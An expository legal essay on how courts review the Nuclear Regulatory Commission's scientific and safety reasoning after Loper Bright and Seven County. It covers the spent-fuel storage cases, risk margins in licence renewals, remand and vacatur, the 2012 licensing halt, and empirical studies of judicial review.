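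Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, distinguishes three kinds of agency expertise: knowledge of what its statute means, which may come from helping to put the statute into effect at the start; experience in making policy; and competence in science. *Loper Bright* reduces the weight of the first kind but leaves the other two largely alone, because Roberts wrote that the APA still requires deferential review of an agency's policymaking and fact-finding.

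### Questions of fact and policy

The Supreme Court showed how far this deference can go in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal agency, the Surface Transportation Board, had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Board's environmental impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long, but the D.C. Circuit found it inadequate because it did not fully examine the effects of drilling more oil in the basin and refining that oil elsewhere.

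All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, called deference the central principle of judicial review in NEPA cases. He thought courts should accept an agency's choices about how much detail to include, which effects to study and how far to trace them, if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". He cited *Baltimore Gas* for the view that courts must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictive or scientific judgments. He said this was compatible with *Loper Bright* because the board was using discretion that NEPA gave it, and was not asking the Court to accept its reading of the statute.

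*Seven County* clearly helps the NRC when a challenger attacks one of its environmental statements, as Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club did in the 2026 case about severe accidents. It less obviously helps when someone attacks a safety finding. Kavanaugh's argument relied heavily on NEPA being purely procedural, so that a gap in an environmental statement doesn't in itself make the approval wrong. He also worried that judges had let opponents use a modest procedural requirement to delay projects for years.

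A finding of adequate protection, by contrast, is a condition Congress set for the licence. If the finding has no reasonable basis, the NRC has not met that condition, and a court can't excuse that failure by treating the finding as only one input among many.

The effects in *Seven County* were also outside the board's control. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not with Kavanaugh's reasoning, pointed out that the board had no authority to reject the railway because of harm from the oil it would carry. The NRC, by contrast, exists mainly to prevent reactor accidents.

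On the other hand, the argument for deferring to agency expertise is probably stronger for a safety finding than for an environmental statement. Judges are no better at predicting whether a cooling system will work than at predicting the effects of a railway, and the NRC has spent decades studying reactor safety. A court could reasonably defer to the NRC's engineering and still be stricter about whether the agency had made and explained each finding the Act requires.

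### Value choices presented as science

The most serious criticism of extra deference is that it rewards agencies for disguising policy choices as science. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler 2021) discusses what the law professor Wendy Wagner called the "science charade", in which agencies exaggerate how much science contributed to a decision to avoid answering for the policy choices in it. If courts review scientific conclusions less closely than other reasons, agencies have an incentive to describe their reasons as scientific whenever they can.

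Yellin explains why it is so hard to separate the two. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether workers who breathe ten parts per million of benzene, an industrial chemical, are more likely to get leukaemia. The studies cover few people at such low levels and give conflicting results. The regulator could mistakenly restrict a harmless exposure or allow a harmful one. If it demands very strong evidence before it acts, it will make the first mistake less often and the second more often. Statisticians can calculate how often each would happen, but they can't say which is worse. When the regulator reports that the evidence "does not establish" a danger, it has already made a judgment about which mistake is worse, perhaps without noticing.

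The zero in Table S-3 is open to the same criticism. The staff made technical estimates of meteors and faults, but turning a small and uncertain number into zero was not a technical decision. O'Connor called the zero a "policy judgment" but, in the same opinion, deferred to it as a scientific prediction.

Political pressure could make this worse. Scoville (2022) argues that presidents have gained influence over agencies, and that strong presidential control combined with extra deference lets agencies disguise politically motivated decisions as scientific ones. This concern applies to the NRC, which the President has told to issue licences faster. If it relaxes a requirement, it may find it safer to tell a court that it had overestimated the risk than to admit that it now accepts more risk.

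Elliott, a former law clerk to Bazelon, concludes that judges should question the agency more closely when the science is unsettled, the reverse of the Court's approach, because policy then has more influence on the decision and the evidence is more likely to change. Judges could do this without settling the science themselves, by checking that the agency had studied the issue in depth, explained its reasoning, had a decent amount of scientific support, and documented its evidence well enough for someone to reconsider the decision later. Elliott also suspects that judges like extra deference because it spares them tedious work.

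### Can judges weigh rival models?

The main argument for extra deference is that judges are poorly equipped to make better decisions than the agency, because they are usually generalists with no scientific training. Adler points out that judges on the D.C. Circuit may see only a handful of clean-air cases every few years, while staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) work on the subject full time. If two computer models gave different odds of a reactor accident, a judge would probably favour the one whose supporting brief was better written.

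Adler adds that science changes, and that an agency can revise its view more easily than a court can reverse a precedent. Congress also gave these decisions to agencies. Because scientific and policy judgments are so hard to separate, a court that rejects the agency's science will often reject its policy too.

This last argument rests on the same observation as the critics' argument but supports the opposite conclusion. Both sides can be partly right. If a scientific conclusion contains a policy choice, judges have good reason not to replace that choice with their own. But they also have good reason to make the agency identify the choice and defend it as policy, and they can do this without understanding either computer model.

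Judges have sometimes examined technical evidence in detail. Yellin describes a case in which the Fifth Circuit recalculated the figures behind Texas's estimates of air pollution. In another, the D.C. Circuit considered a challenge to the computer model that the AEC had used to judge whether emergency cooling systems would work. These cases show that judges can follow a technical dispute and find mistakes in it, but not that they would make better predictions than the agency.

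### How lower courts use the sentence

Critics and defenders also disagree about what courts do in practice. Elliott describes the practice as "no look" review, in which a court declares a subject to be on the frontiers of science, cites *Baltimore Gas* and upholds the agency without answering the challenger's arguments. The main example is *Hayward v. Department of Labor* (2008). A widow sought compensation after her husband, who had been exposed to radiation at a federal facility, died of cancer. The department had to decide whether the radiation had probably caused it. She argued that his cancer was so rare that it was unlikely to have any other cause, but the department refused to consider this. The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal, citing *Baltimore Gas*.

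If Elliott's account is right, the court misapplied the sentence. The cause of one man's cancer is a question of past fact, not a prediction, and Elliott found nothing in the opinion to suggest that the Department of Labor had special expertise in radiation. But one case can't show how often courts make this mistake.

Adler, by contrast, finds in his survey of the cases that courts defer to agencies on science "consistently, and fairly systematically", but still enforce some limits. He relies mainly on two cases that the EPA lost in the D.C. Circuit.

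In a 1994 case, the EPA had classed a chemical called MDI as a high-risk air pollutant, using a model that assumed people would inhale it as a gas. But MDI is a solid at the temperatures the EPA had assumed. The agency suggested that it might still disperse as a gas, but did not adequately answer the evidence against this. The court accepted that a model need not fit every chemical perfectly, but found no rational relationship between this model and MDI.

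The other case, from 1999, concerned limits on ozone, which harms the lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet light. Studies suggested that cutting ozone near the ground could cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The EPA gave these studies no weight because it thought the law required it to consider only the harm from breathing ozone. The D.C. Circuit disagreed and sent the rule back. The EPA then considered the studies, concluded that they were too uncertain to justify a weaker limit, and kept the rule, which the court then upheld.

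The EPA lost the 1999 ozone case because it gave a risk zero weight. The NRC had also set a risk at zero in the case it won in 1983, but it had discussed the risk and explained why it chose zero. The ozone limit stayed the same after the EPA lost, which shows that a challenger may gain little by winning on this ground.

It is hard to measure how much the extra deference adds to ordinary deference. Elliott complains that no court has ever explained the difference. *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) notes that some scholars consider the standards of review indeterminate. *Deference Realities* (2026), a historical study of how agencies have fared in court since 1875, raises the possibility that the law on deference does not affect who wins.

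Adler would change the standard only where an agency's decision restricts a constitutional right or classifies people by a characteristic such as race or sex. In those cases, he thinks judges should make the agency prove its scientific claims. In all other cases, he would leave any change to Congress, which wrote the APA's deferential standard and could replace it with a stricter one for nuclear safety.

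## When is an explanation of nuclear risk good enough?

In three NEPA cases decided between 2012 and 2026, the D.C. Circuit examined the NRC's reasons for treating a nuclear hazard as minor at plants across the country. The NRC lost in 2012 and won in 2016 and 2026. The court started from a deferential standard each time, so the different results depended largely on what the NRC had written.

### 2012: leaks that had done no harm

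Nuclear plants cool their spent fuel in deep pools of water. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit told the NRC to consider whether there would be somewhere else to put the fuel by the time a plant's licence expired and, if not, whether it could safely stay at the plant. In response, the NRC predicted in its 1984 Waste Confidence Decision that a permanent repository would be available by 2007 to 2009. In 1990 it moved the date to 2025. In 2010 it gave no date and predicted that a repository would be available "when necessary". It also concluded that fuel could safely stay at a plant for sixty years after the plant's licensed life ended, up from thirty.

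The NRC supported these changes with an environmental assessment, a shorter document that lets an agency skip the full impact statement if it finds no significant impact. Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups sued. The NRC argued that it hadn't licensed anything, but the court held that NEPA applied because nobody could reopen the general findings when a plant later sought a licence.

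Some pools had already leaked into the groundwater. The NRC reasoned that because those leaks had a negligible near-term effect on health, future leaks would not have a significant impact either. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, held that this did not follow, because the past leaks might have been harmless due to conditions at those sites, or even "sheer luck". Suppose three pools have leaked, all at plants built on thick clay with no wells nearby. Those leaks would be weak evidence about a pool on sandy soil beside a town's water supply, or about how any pool will hold up when it is thirty years older.

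The NRC also pointed to its inspections and to improvements that a task force had recommended. Sentelle gave the improvements little weight because they were untested. He read the argument about inspections as a claim that leaks won't happen because the NRC is "on duty". An inspection programme could not by itself support a scientific finding about the pools, especially over a period that might approach a century at some plants.

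If a pool loses its water, the fuel can overheat and burn. The NRC had studied the probability of such a fire and found it very low, but had not examined the consequences. Sentelle held that an agency must normally examine both, because even a very unlikely fire can have a large expected harm if it would do enough damage. The agency may leave out the consequences only if the event is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero. Sentelle also rejected the challengers' view that any higher probability called for a full impact statement, since the NRC might still find the expected harm insignificant after weighing both probability and damage.

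The missing repository raised the same problem. The NRC had found "reasonable assurance" that one would exist in time. That level of confidence is enough to license a reactor, but it leaves a real chance of failure. The NRC had not considered what would happen if the fuel stayed at the plants permanently. The court vacated the findings and the accompanying rule, and the agency stopped all licensing that relied on them, as the NRC's *Waste Confidence* page records.

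### 2016: a fuller study with admitted gaps

In 2014 the NRC issued a new rule, supported by a full generic environmental impact statement. Several states and environmental groups sued again and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). Sentelle wrote this opinion too, so a change of author doesn't explain the different result.

The states argued that the NRC had ignored sudden, large leaks from the pools, and that existing monitoring did not resolve the problem. But this time the NRC had done more than cite its monitoring. According to Garcia's later summary of its defence, the NRC had analysed how leaks could start and spread, what would determine the harm, and what would happen if a leak went unnoticed for a long time. It cited the monitoring rules only as a reason why a plant would probably detect a large leak. The court accepted this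 defence.

The D.C. Circuit acknowledged the study's weaknesses. The earthquake data for pool fires covered about 70% of reactor sites. The NRC based its estimates on two plants, with about 300 and 860 people per square mile nearby, and admitted that an accident could do more harm at a more densely populated site. For leaks, the NRC used specific low values without estimating how inaccurate they might be.

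In 2012 Sentelle had approved of generic analysis partly because the NRC used "conservative bounding assumptions", meaning values bad enough to cover every plant. The court now accepted that the new study was not strictly bounding, but held that it only had to be "thorough and comprehensive" and deal with risks that were "essentially common" to all plants. This made the NRC's task easier, but where the study used typical values instead of worst-case ones, people living near an unusual plant would have to raise the objection that it was different. The court thought they could do so by asking the NRC to waive the rule for that plant, and the NRC conceded that courts can review a refusal.

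Some of the NRC's assumptions were about the distant future. For example, it assumed that plants would empty their spent fuel pools within sixty years of shutting down. Its own rules require this, but it also gave three other reasons to expect it: the fuel doesn't need a pool for longer than that, dry storage costs less to operate, and plants had so far closed their pools sooner.

The NRC also assumed that somebody would look after the fuel forever. It acknowledged that the consequences would be "catastrophic" if nobody did, but considered this a remote possibility because a government was unlikely to abandon such visible sites. It discussed the chance that a repository would never be built, but did not give a number. The court accepted this because the challengers had not explained how anyone could calculate it.

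### 2026: older parts and worse storms

In *Beyond Nuclear*, the licence renewal case, the NRC based its "small" finding on estimates that multiply the expected frequency of a severe accident by the radiation dose to the surrounding population. That dose is measured in person-rem, so if 1,000 people each receive one rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem. An accident that is expected once in 100,000 years and would deliver 10 million person-rem counts as 100 person-rem per year.

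The result depends heavily on how often equipment fails. The NRC assumed a constant failure rate, so a part was no more likely to fail in a plant's seventieth year than in its thirtieth. The two environmental groups thought the rate should rise with age. *Petitioners' Final Opening Brief*, by their lawyers Curran and Leary (2025), argued that the NRC had conceded that the effects of ageing were foreseeable and uncertain, and that it could not use its safety reviews in place of an environmental study of those effects. The brief also cited NRC documents from 2014, including a five-volume study that reported gaps in knowledge about how equipment behaves after sixty years.

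The groups' other main complaint was that the NRC gave its reasons too late. In reply to their comments on the draft, the NRC had said that the effects of ageing and climate change on accident risk were "outside the scope" of the environmental review. According to *Petitioners' Initial Reply Brief* (Curran and Leary, 2025), the NRC's lawyers then told the court both that these effects were too speculative to study and that the NRC had studied them and found them insignificant. The groups argued that these reasons contradicted each other and that the NRC had not given them at the time, as the *Chenery* rule requires.

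Garcia read the same passages differently and found adequate reasons in the impact statement itself. On ageing, the NRC had explained that its rules require owners to manage the deterioration of passive parts and monitor the performance of active systems, and that it expected these programmes to keep failure rates nearly constant. The research gaps of 2014 had led to years of further work and updated guidance, and the groups gave no concrete reason to think that the programmes would fail.

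On climate change, the NRC had written that earthquakes and fires usually contribute much more to a plant's risk than wind and floods do. Its rules require important equipment to withstand natural disasters, and it thought the margin in its estimates was large enough to cover factors it had "imperfectly quantified". It would consider significant new information when individual plants applied for renewal. The court treated the decision not to model future storms as a choice about how deeply to study one input, and judges must respect such choices under *Seven County*.

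The groups relied on the 2012 decision, so Garcia had to explain why it didn't apply. In that case, the NRC had used its compliance programme as a substitute for studying future leaks. In *Beyond Nuclear*, it had studied severe accidents and used its regulations to support one assumption in the study.

The distinction is sound, but a lot depends on how broadly a court describes the subject of the study. The regulations support only one assumption among many in a study of severe accidents, but they provide most of the answer in a study of the effect of ageing, because the failure rate will stay constant only if the programmes work. Garcia chose the broader description, reasoning that ageing and climate change are causes of accidents and that NEPA addresses the harm the accidents would do.

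The NRC's reasoning about storms is weaker than its reasoning about ageing. The groups' main argument was that storms are getting worse, but the NRC relied on current data to conclude that storms matter little, much as it had once relied on past leaks. The main difference from 2012 is that the NRC could now also rely on a large margin.

### How large is the margin?

The average margin of 120 comes from comparing the NRC's 1996 values, at the upper end of a 95% confidence range, with estimates that plants later produced when they applied for license renewal. If the newer estimate is 1, the old bound is 120, so the risk would have to rise by 11,900% to reach it. The NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants*, issued in 2024, describes the change as "a decrease of more than 10,000 percent". This is impossible because nothing can fall by more than 100%,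 and the actual decrease is about 99.2%.

The factor of 120 already includes accidents that start with external events such as earthquakes, at least for most plants. It does not include four other sources of extra risk, which the NRC counted separately:

- increases in the power at which reactors run
- fuel that produces more energy before the plant replaces it
- accidents while a reactor is shut down or running at low power
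- accidents in spent fuel pools

The NRC estimated that together these could raise the risk by a factor of up to four or five, which would reduce the margin from 120 to between 24 and 30. (The NRC also calls this an increase of 400 to 500 percent, which taken literally means a factor of five or six and a margin of 20 to 24.) Garcia mentioned the factor of four or five but still described the margin as more than a hundredfold. A margin of 24 might well have satisfied the court too.

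Part of the 120-fold difference also comes from comparing ordinary estimates with deliberately high ones. For accidents that start inside the plant, the NRC found that the newer figures were about 30 times lower on average than its central estimates from 1996.

The 1996 statement concluded that uncertainty could change the estimates by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but more recent work suggests a factor of about 10 or less. The remaining margin of 24 to 30 comfortably covers the newer figure but would not cover the upper end of the older range.

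An average can also hide large differences between plants, as these figures from the NRC's appendix on accidents show. The ratios differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded estimates.

| Plant | 1996 upper bound (person-rem per reactor per year) | Newer estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon, California | 346 | 101 | 3 |
| Surry, Virginia | 1,200 | 36 | 33 |
| Salem, New Jersey | 6,059 | 156 | 39 |
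| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 4,010 | 4 | 1,055 |

The appendix gives ratios for 101 reactors, some of which have since closed. A few very high ratios pull up the average, and the median is only 39. At Diablo Canyon, a fourfold increase would be enough to take the newer estimate above the 1996 bound.

This does not mean the risk at Diablo Canyon is large. In 1996 the NRC classed the risk as small at every plant, including Indian Point in New York, where the bound was 9,727. The NRC could argue that Diablo Canyon's risk would still be small even if it exceeded 346. But it would have to make that argument, because citing an average margin of 120 doesn't answer an objection about a plant whose own margin is 3.

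### What the model leaves out

A margin is most useful against errors in what the model already includes. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails once in every 100 times operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. If ageing doubles each pump's failure rate, they fail together four times as often, and a margin of 24 easily covers this. But suppose both pumps depend on one old cable, which the model ignores and which also fails once in 100 times. The plant will then lose both pumps about 100 times as often as the model predicts. Real models allow for some shared failures, but only those somebody thought to include.

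The risk from a cause that the model omits could be of any size, and comparing the results with the 1996 estimates does not help if those estimates omitted it too. The NRC left out sabotage both times, for example, because it could not accurately quantify the threat. It said that its security rules kept the risk small and that an attack would do no more damage than the severe accidents it had already studied. The second point is a reasonable argument about damage, but the finding depends on damage multiplied by probability. If an attack would do the same damage as an accident but were ten times as likely, it would add ten times as much risk as the accident.

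The estimates also treat each reactor separately, although many American plants have two reactors and a few have three. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to fuel melting in three reactors at the Fukushima plant in Japan. The NRC acknowledged that its risk estimates did not explicitly address this kind of accident. It was studying a site with two reactors, but had not published results for the whole site when it issued the impact statement. If the results were significant, it would have to consider them in later renewals.

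These omissions don't show that the total risk is large, and no agency can model everything. The groups in *Beyond Nuclear* also made the NRC's task easier by not estimating how much ageing or storms might add to the risk. But the NRC and the plants' owners have the models and most of the data, so judges give the agency a considerable advantage if they expect challengers to produce an estimate. In 2012, Sentelle did not ask the states to estimate future leaks.

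### Risks the NRC declined to study

Two other appeals courts have ruled against the NRC because it refused to consider an issue at all. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), a local group wanted the agency to consider design changes that might reduce the harm from a severe accident at the Limerick plant, near Philadelphia. The NRC refused, relying on a general policy statement in which it had concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, held that the NRC could not rely on the policy statement instead of carefully considering the design changes. Meeting the safety standard in the Atomic Energy Act did not excuse the NRC from its separate duty under NEPA to look at alternatives.

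The states cited *Limerick* in 2016 to argue that the NRC had to study accidents plant by plant. The D.C. Circuit replied that *Limerick* did not bind it and had not barred the NRC from addressing the subject in a general rule. The NRC published a study of possible safety improvements at the Limerick plant in 1989, and later required a similar study from any plant seeking renewal that had not already done one. Those studies supplied most of the newer estimates behind the 120-fold margin.

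The other case was *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), about a plan to store spent fuel in dry casks at Diablo Canyon. The challengers included the group that had won the 1986 case about the plant's pools. The NRC refused as a matter of principle to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review. It argued, among other things, that nobody could calculate the probability of an attack and that a public review was the wrong place for security information. The Ninth Circuit rejected these reasons because an agency can assess a risk without quantifying it exactly, and can consider the subject while keeping sensitive details secret.

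After the case returned to the NRC, the agency examined possible attacks on the casks. It found that even the most severe plausible attack it considered would not cause immediate or later health effects. The Ninth Circuit upheld this conclusion in 2011.

The Third Circuit reached the opposite result in 2009, when New Jersey asked for a study of terrorism before the NRC renewed the Oyster Creek plant's licence. NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's decision, and the court thought that renewing a licence was not a close enough cause of an attack. It added that the NRC had in any case compared the damage from sabotage with that from a severe accident, and that New Jersey had not shown how an attack would differ.

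The Third and Ninth Circuits disagree about a legal question that better evidence wouldn't settle. The Third Circuit treated the attacker as the cause of the damage. But a reactor contains the material that makes an attack so dangerous, and renewing the licence keeps it running longer. *Seven County* probably strengthens the Third Circuit's position, since the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on which effects to study. For now, the NRC analyses terrorism in its environmental reviews only for sites within the Ninth Circuit's territory in the West. Even there, it considers the comparison in its generic statement sufficient for licence renewals.

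### Tests for an explanation

The tests from these cases are easiest to see in an example. Suppose the NRC finds that accidents at a new type of sealed reactor would have a small environmental impact at any site. The manufacturer wants each reactor to run for twenty years without anyone opening it. The first three have run for four years without a leak, and the NRC plans to inspect the seals every year. A court that followed these decisions would ask several questions:

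- Does the evidence reach as far as the conclusion? Four years without a leak at three sites doesn't show what will happen in the fifteenth year or on different ground. The NRC would need some analysis of how the seals age and where a leak would go.
- Did the NRC consider both how likely a leak is and how much harm it would do? It could leave out the harm only if the probability were effectively zero.
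- What remains if someone deletes every sentence about inspections? If only the clean record remains, the NRC is in much the same position as in 2012. If a study of leaks remains, it can use the inspections to support an assumption in that study, such as how quickly somebody would notice a leak.
- If the NRC relies on a margin, is it large enough for the uncertainties that it knows about? The NRC should subtract any extra risks it has counted separately, and identify what the model omits.
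- If the NRC left a risk out entirely, did it have a good reason? An earlier policy statement was not enough in *Limerick*, and the difficulty of calculating a probability was not enough in the Ninth Circuit.
- Can the neighbours of an unusual site still raise what makes it different? The D.C. Circuit pointed to the NRC's waiver procedure in both of the cases that the agency won.

The court would not require a perfect study or a worst-case value for every input. After *Beyond Nuclear*, a challenger who thinks the seals will fail sooner should put an estimate in the record and explain why the resulting increase in risk would exceed the NRC's margin.

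## What happens when the reasons fail, and what does review achieve?

A challenger who proves that the NRC's reasons were inadequate may still not get what they wanted. The court can't refuse the licence, because Congress gave that decision to the NRC. It normally remands the decision, returning it to the NRC for further reasoning. It may also vacate the decision, which cancels it in the meantime.

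Whether the court only remands the decision or also vacates the licence can matter more than the ruling. For example, the NRC licensed the reactor beside the river because of a levee that turned out to be too low. If the court only remands, the plant can keep running while the NRC considers whether the generators on their ten-metre platform would stay dry, but if it also vacates the licence, the plant has to stop.

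### Leaving a flawed decision in place

The usual test for choosing between these remedies comes from another NRC case, *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, decided by the D.C. Circuit in 1993. Congress had told the NRC to recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates. Allied-Signal, which converted uranium into a form suitable for enrichment, asked for relief because it couldn't pass the fees on to its customers. The NRC had exempted nonprofit universities partly for that reason but refused Allied-Signal's request, and the court found its explanation inadequate.

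The court nevertheless left the fees in place while the NRC reconsidered. It weighed how serious the flaw was, and so how doubtful it was that the agency had chosen correctly, and how much disruption it would cause to cancel a decision that the agency might later restore. The court thought the NRC might well be able to justify the fees. If the court cancelled them, the NRC would have to refund the money and probably couldn't collect it again.

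In the flood example, both considerations favour leaving the licence in place. The drawings suggest the NRC could justify the licence on a second attempt, and shutting down a working plant would be costly. If nobody had started building and the record contained no evidence of other flood protection, the court would have good reason to vacate the licence.

Some judges think the law doesn't give them this choice. Section 706 of the APA tells a court to "hold unlawful and set aside" arbitrary agency action, and in 1994 Judge Randolph of the D.C. Circuit argued that this requires vacatur. Judge Sentelle took a similar view in a 2002 dissent, ten years before he wrote the opinion that vacated the NRC's findings on spent fuel. A practical objection is that an agency whose rule stays in force has little reason to fix it quickly. But automatic vacatur would sometimes harm people who had no part in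 the agency's mistake, and the D.C. Circuit still uses the *Allied-Signal* test.

The Supreme Court has made vacatur less likely in challenges to environmental reviews. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in *Seven County*, the 2025 railway case, that a gap in an environmental statement doesn't necessarily require a court to cancel the project's approval. A challenger may need to give the court reason to think that a fuller study would have led the agency to refuse.

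### Mistakes that make no difference

Even a proven mistake may lead to neither remedy, because section 706 lets a court overlook harmless mistakes. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' benefits, the Supreme Court held that whoever challenges an agency's decision normally has to show that the mistake did harm.

This is easy to apply at the extremes. If the NRC misprints the flood height in one table but uses the correct figure in its analysis, the mistake is harmless. If the NRC refuses a licence on two separate grounds and makes clear that either would be enough, a court can uphold the refusal even if one ground is wrong.

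The case is much harder when the agency would probably have reached the same result for a reason it never gave. Under the *Chenery* rule, the court may not supply that reason, but under an ordinary harmless-error test it would ask whether the mistake changed the outcome. In the 2025 e-cigarette case, the Food and Drug Administration had told manufacturers that their marketing plans were important and then didn't read them. It argued that reading them would have changed nothing. The Supreme Court acknowledged that its own cases supported different answers, and sent the issue back to the lower court without fully resolving it. An agency whose reasons fail will therefore often argue that the mistake was harmless, but it can't count on winning.

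### The licensing halt of 2012

On 8 June 2012 the D.C. Circuit vacated the NRC's rule on storing spent fuel after a plant closes, because the agency had not properly studied leaks, fires or the possible lack of a repository. Ten days later, 24 groups asked the NRC to stop issuing licences that depended on the rule, according to Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *NRC Halts Nuclear Reactor Licensing Decisions* (2012). The commissioners agreed on 7 August by a vote of 5–0.

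The court had not ordered this halt. But the rule had allowed the NRC to leave long-term storage out of each plant's environmental review, and without the rule every review had a gap. The NRC later explained that returning to an earlier version of the rule would not have filled the gap, because the agency would still have had to address the faults the court had found.

The number of decisions affected depends on who counted and when. The groups filed their request in 19 reactor cases. The NRC listed 22 in its August order, because opponents had raised the same issue in three more. In October its staff counted 23 reactor decisions, including some on applications they expected to receive before September 2014. Haney (2012), in *Implementation of Commission Memorandum and Order CLI-12-16*, gives the breakdown:

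- 11 licence renewals, covering 19 reactors
- 10 combined licences to build and operate new reactors
- one early site permit
- one operating licence, for the second reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee

The halt also affected the renewal of two licences for storing spent fuel in dry casks.

The NRC stopped only the last step, issuing licenses. Its staff kept reviewing applications and publishing environmental statements, each with a passage explaining that the NRC would deal with spent fuel separately. Haney expected this to take less than one full-time employee's work.

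In September 2012 the NRC's commissioners told the staff to prepare a full environmental impact statement and finish the new rule within two years. The NRC announced the study in October 2012, published a draft in September 2013 and held public meetings around the country. The commissioners approved the final rule on 26 August 2014. It took effect on 20 October, and the first licence renewal, for the Limerick plant, followed that week (Dillon, 2014, *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*).

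The halt lasted a little over 26 months but delayed the projects by less than that. No licence decisions were imminent when it began, according to Power Magazine. A plant whose owner applies for renewal early enough can keep running after its licence expires, so one of the Indian Point reactors kept running past its expiry date in 2013. Watts Bar did not get its operating licence until October 2015, because the owner was still finishing the plant. Several companies planning new reactors eventually received their licences and then shelved the projects because of the cost.

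The challengers gained a new rule that replaced the old statements of confidence with a record of the environmental impacts of storage, including the impacts if no repository ever opens. The NRC also had to publish a draft and answer criticism of it.

But the NRC again settled the question for all plants at once. In August 2014 it rejected almost all of the 22 contentions about spent fuel that opponents had filed in individual cases, because the new rule covered the subject. Only parts of two Indian Point contentions remained, because they might go beyond the rule. The NRC resumed licensing, and the same court upheld the rule in 2016. The case considerably improved the NRC's explanation but did not change which plants could get a licence.

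### Does review usually change the decision?

One case can't show what normally happens after a remand. The best-known study is *To the Chevron Station* (1990), in which the law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott examined a large sample of federal appeals court decisions from selected years between 1965 and 1988. They also followed up cases that the courts had sent back, and found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of them. (This is the same Elliott who later criticised "no look" review.)

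On this evidence, remands have a real effect, although the agency usually keeps most of its original position. But the figure is old and covers many kinds of agencies. A benefits office can change its mind about one person's claim more easily than the NRC can about a reactor that a company has already built. Whether a change is "major" is also partly a matter of judgment.

William Jordan's later study, *Ossification Revisited* (2000), focused on rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back as arbitrary between 1985 and 1995. It found that most agencies still carried out their policies, often by explaining them better. This resembles the NRC's experience after 2012. The two studies' findings can both be true, since an agency may make a major change to a rule and still achieve its main aim.

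Neither study measures how agencies act differently because they expect to be sued. If the NRC's lawyers read a draft and ask the engineers to study leaks properly before anyone sues, the prospect of review has changed the decision without producing a case to count. Fear of a lawsuit could also make an agency pad its documents or abandon a useful rule, and these effects would be just as hard to detect.

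### Are the judges neutral?

Even if review changes decisions, it may not change them for good reasons. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, studied appeals court rulings from 1996 to 2006 on decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. They generally classed an agency's decision as liberal if a company challenged it, and as conservative if a union or public interest group did. They compared how often judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents voted to uphold each kind.

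| Judges appointed by | Votes to uphold liberal decisions | Votes to uphold conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidents | 72% | 55% |
| Republican presidents | 58% | 72% |

The gaps of 14 to 17 percentage points are large for a test meant to check only whether the agency reasoned properly. They were wider when all three judges on a panel came from the same party. Miles and Sunstein concluded that courts should perhaps review agencies less strictly.

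But both groups of judges still upheld most decisions of both kinds, so politics influenced the results but didn't determine them. The study also doesn't cover the NRC, and nuclear power doesn't divide the parties as clearly as labour law does. Sentelle, a Reagan appointee, ruled against the agency in 2012 and for it in 2016. The numbers are a good reason to prefer narrow questions, such as whether the NRC studied the consequences of a fire at all. Such questions leave less room for a judge's politics than asking whether a study was good enough.

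### Does review slow agencies down?

Many administrative lawyers believe that judicial review and other procedural demands have made rulemaking very slow, a problem they call ossification. Jason and Susan Yackee tested this claim in two studies. The first, published in 2010, covered rules from many federal agencies from the 1980s to the 2000s. The second, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), covered the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, which includes the years when courts began to demand fuller reasons. The Yackees found little evidence of a serious or widespread slowdown. Agencies kept issuing many rules, most of them fairly quickly.

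Richard Pierce, who wants courts to keep the duty to give reasons, replied in 2012 that ossification is real. The Department of the Interior issues many routine rules, and nobody had claimed that courts delay those. The problem concerns expensive, controversial rules, which are too few to have much effect on an average. The Yackees also measured the time from proposal to final rule, which leaves out the years an agency may spend preparing its proposal and the rules it never attempts. Their evidence is strong against the claim that review has paralysed agencies in general, but much weaker on rules like those governing spent fuel.

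No study measures whether judicial review has made reactors safer, and it is hard to see how one could directly. If each of the country's 94 reactors had a severe accident once in 100,000 years, there would be about one accident nationwide per thousand years. Even if court cases had halved that rate, nobody could tell from the accident record. Researchers could compare something more frequent, such as equipment failures or design changes after a remand, but they would still have to separate the effect of the courts from that of inspections, industry practice and the NRC's own research.

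### Congress and the President ask for speed

The debate over nuclear licensing now centers on the harm caused by delay. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to license reactors efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation doesn't unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. For some new reactors at existing sites, the Act set a target of 25 months for a final decision. But Congress required the new mission to remain consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, including reasonable assurance of adequate protection, so the NRC must still make the safety finding.

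President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He told the NRC to revise all its regulations and to replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines. The NRC would have at most 18 months to decide an application to build and operate a new reactor, and 12 months for an application to keep an existing one running.

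The order would enforce these deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover from applicants. If the NRC missed a deadline, it presumably could no longer bill for all of its work, but the application would not be approved automatically.

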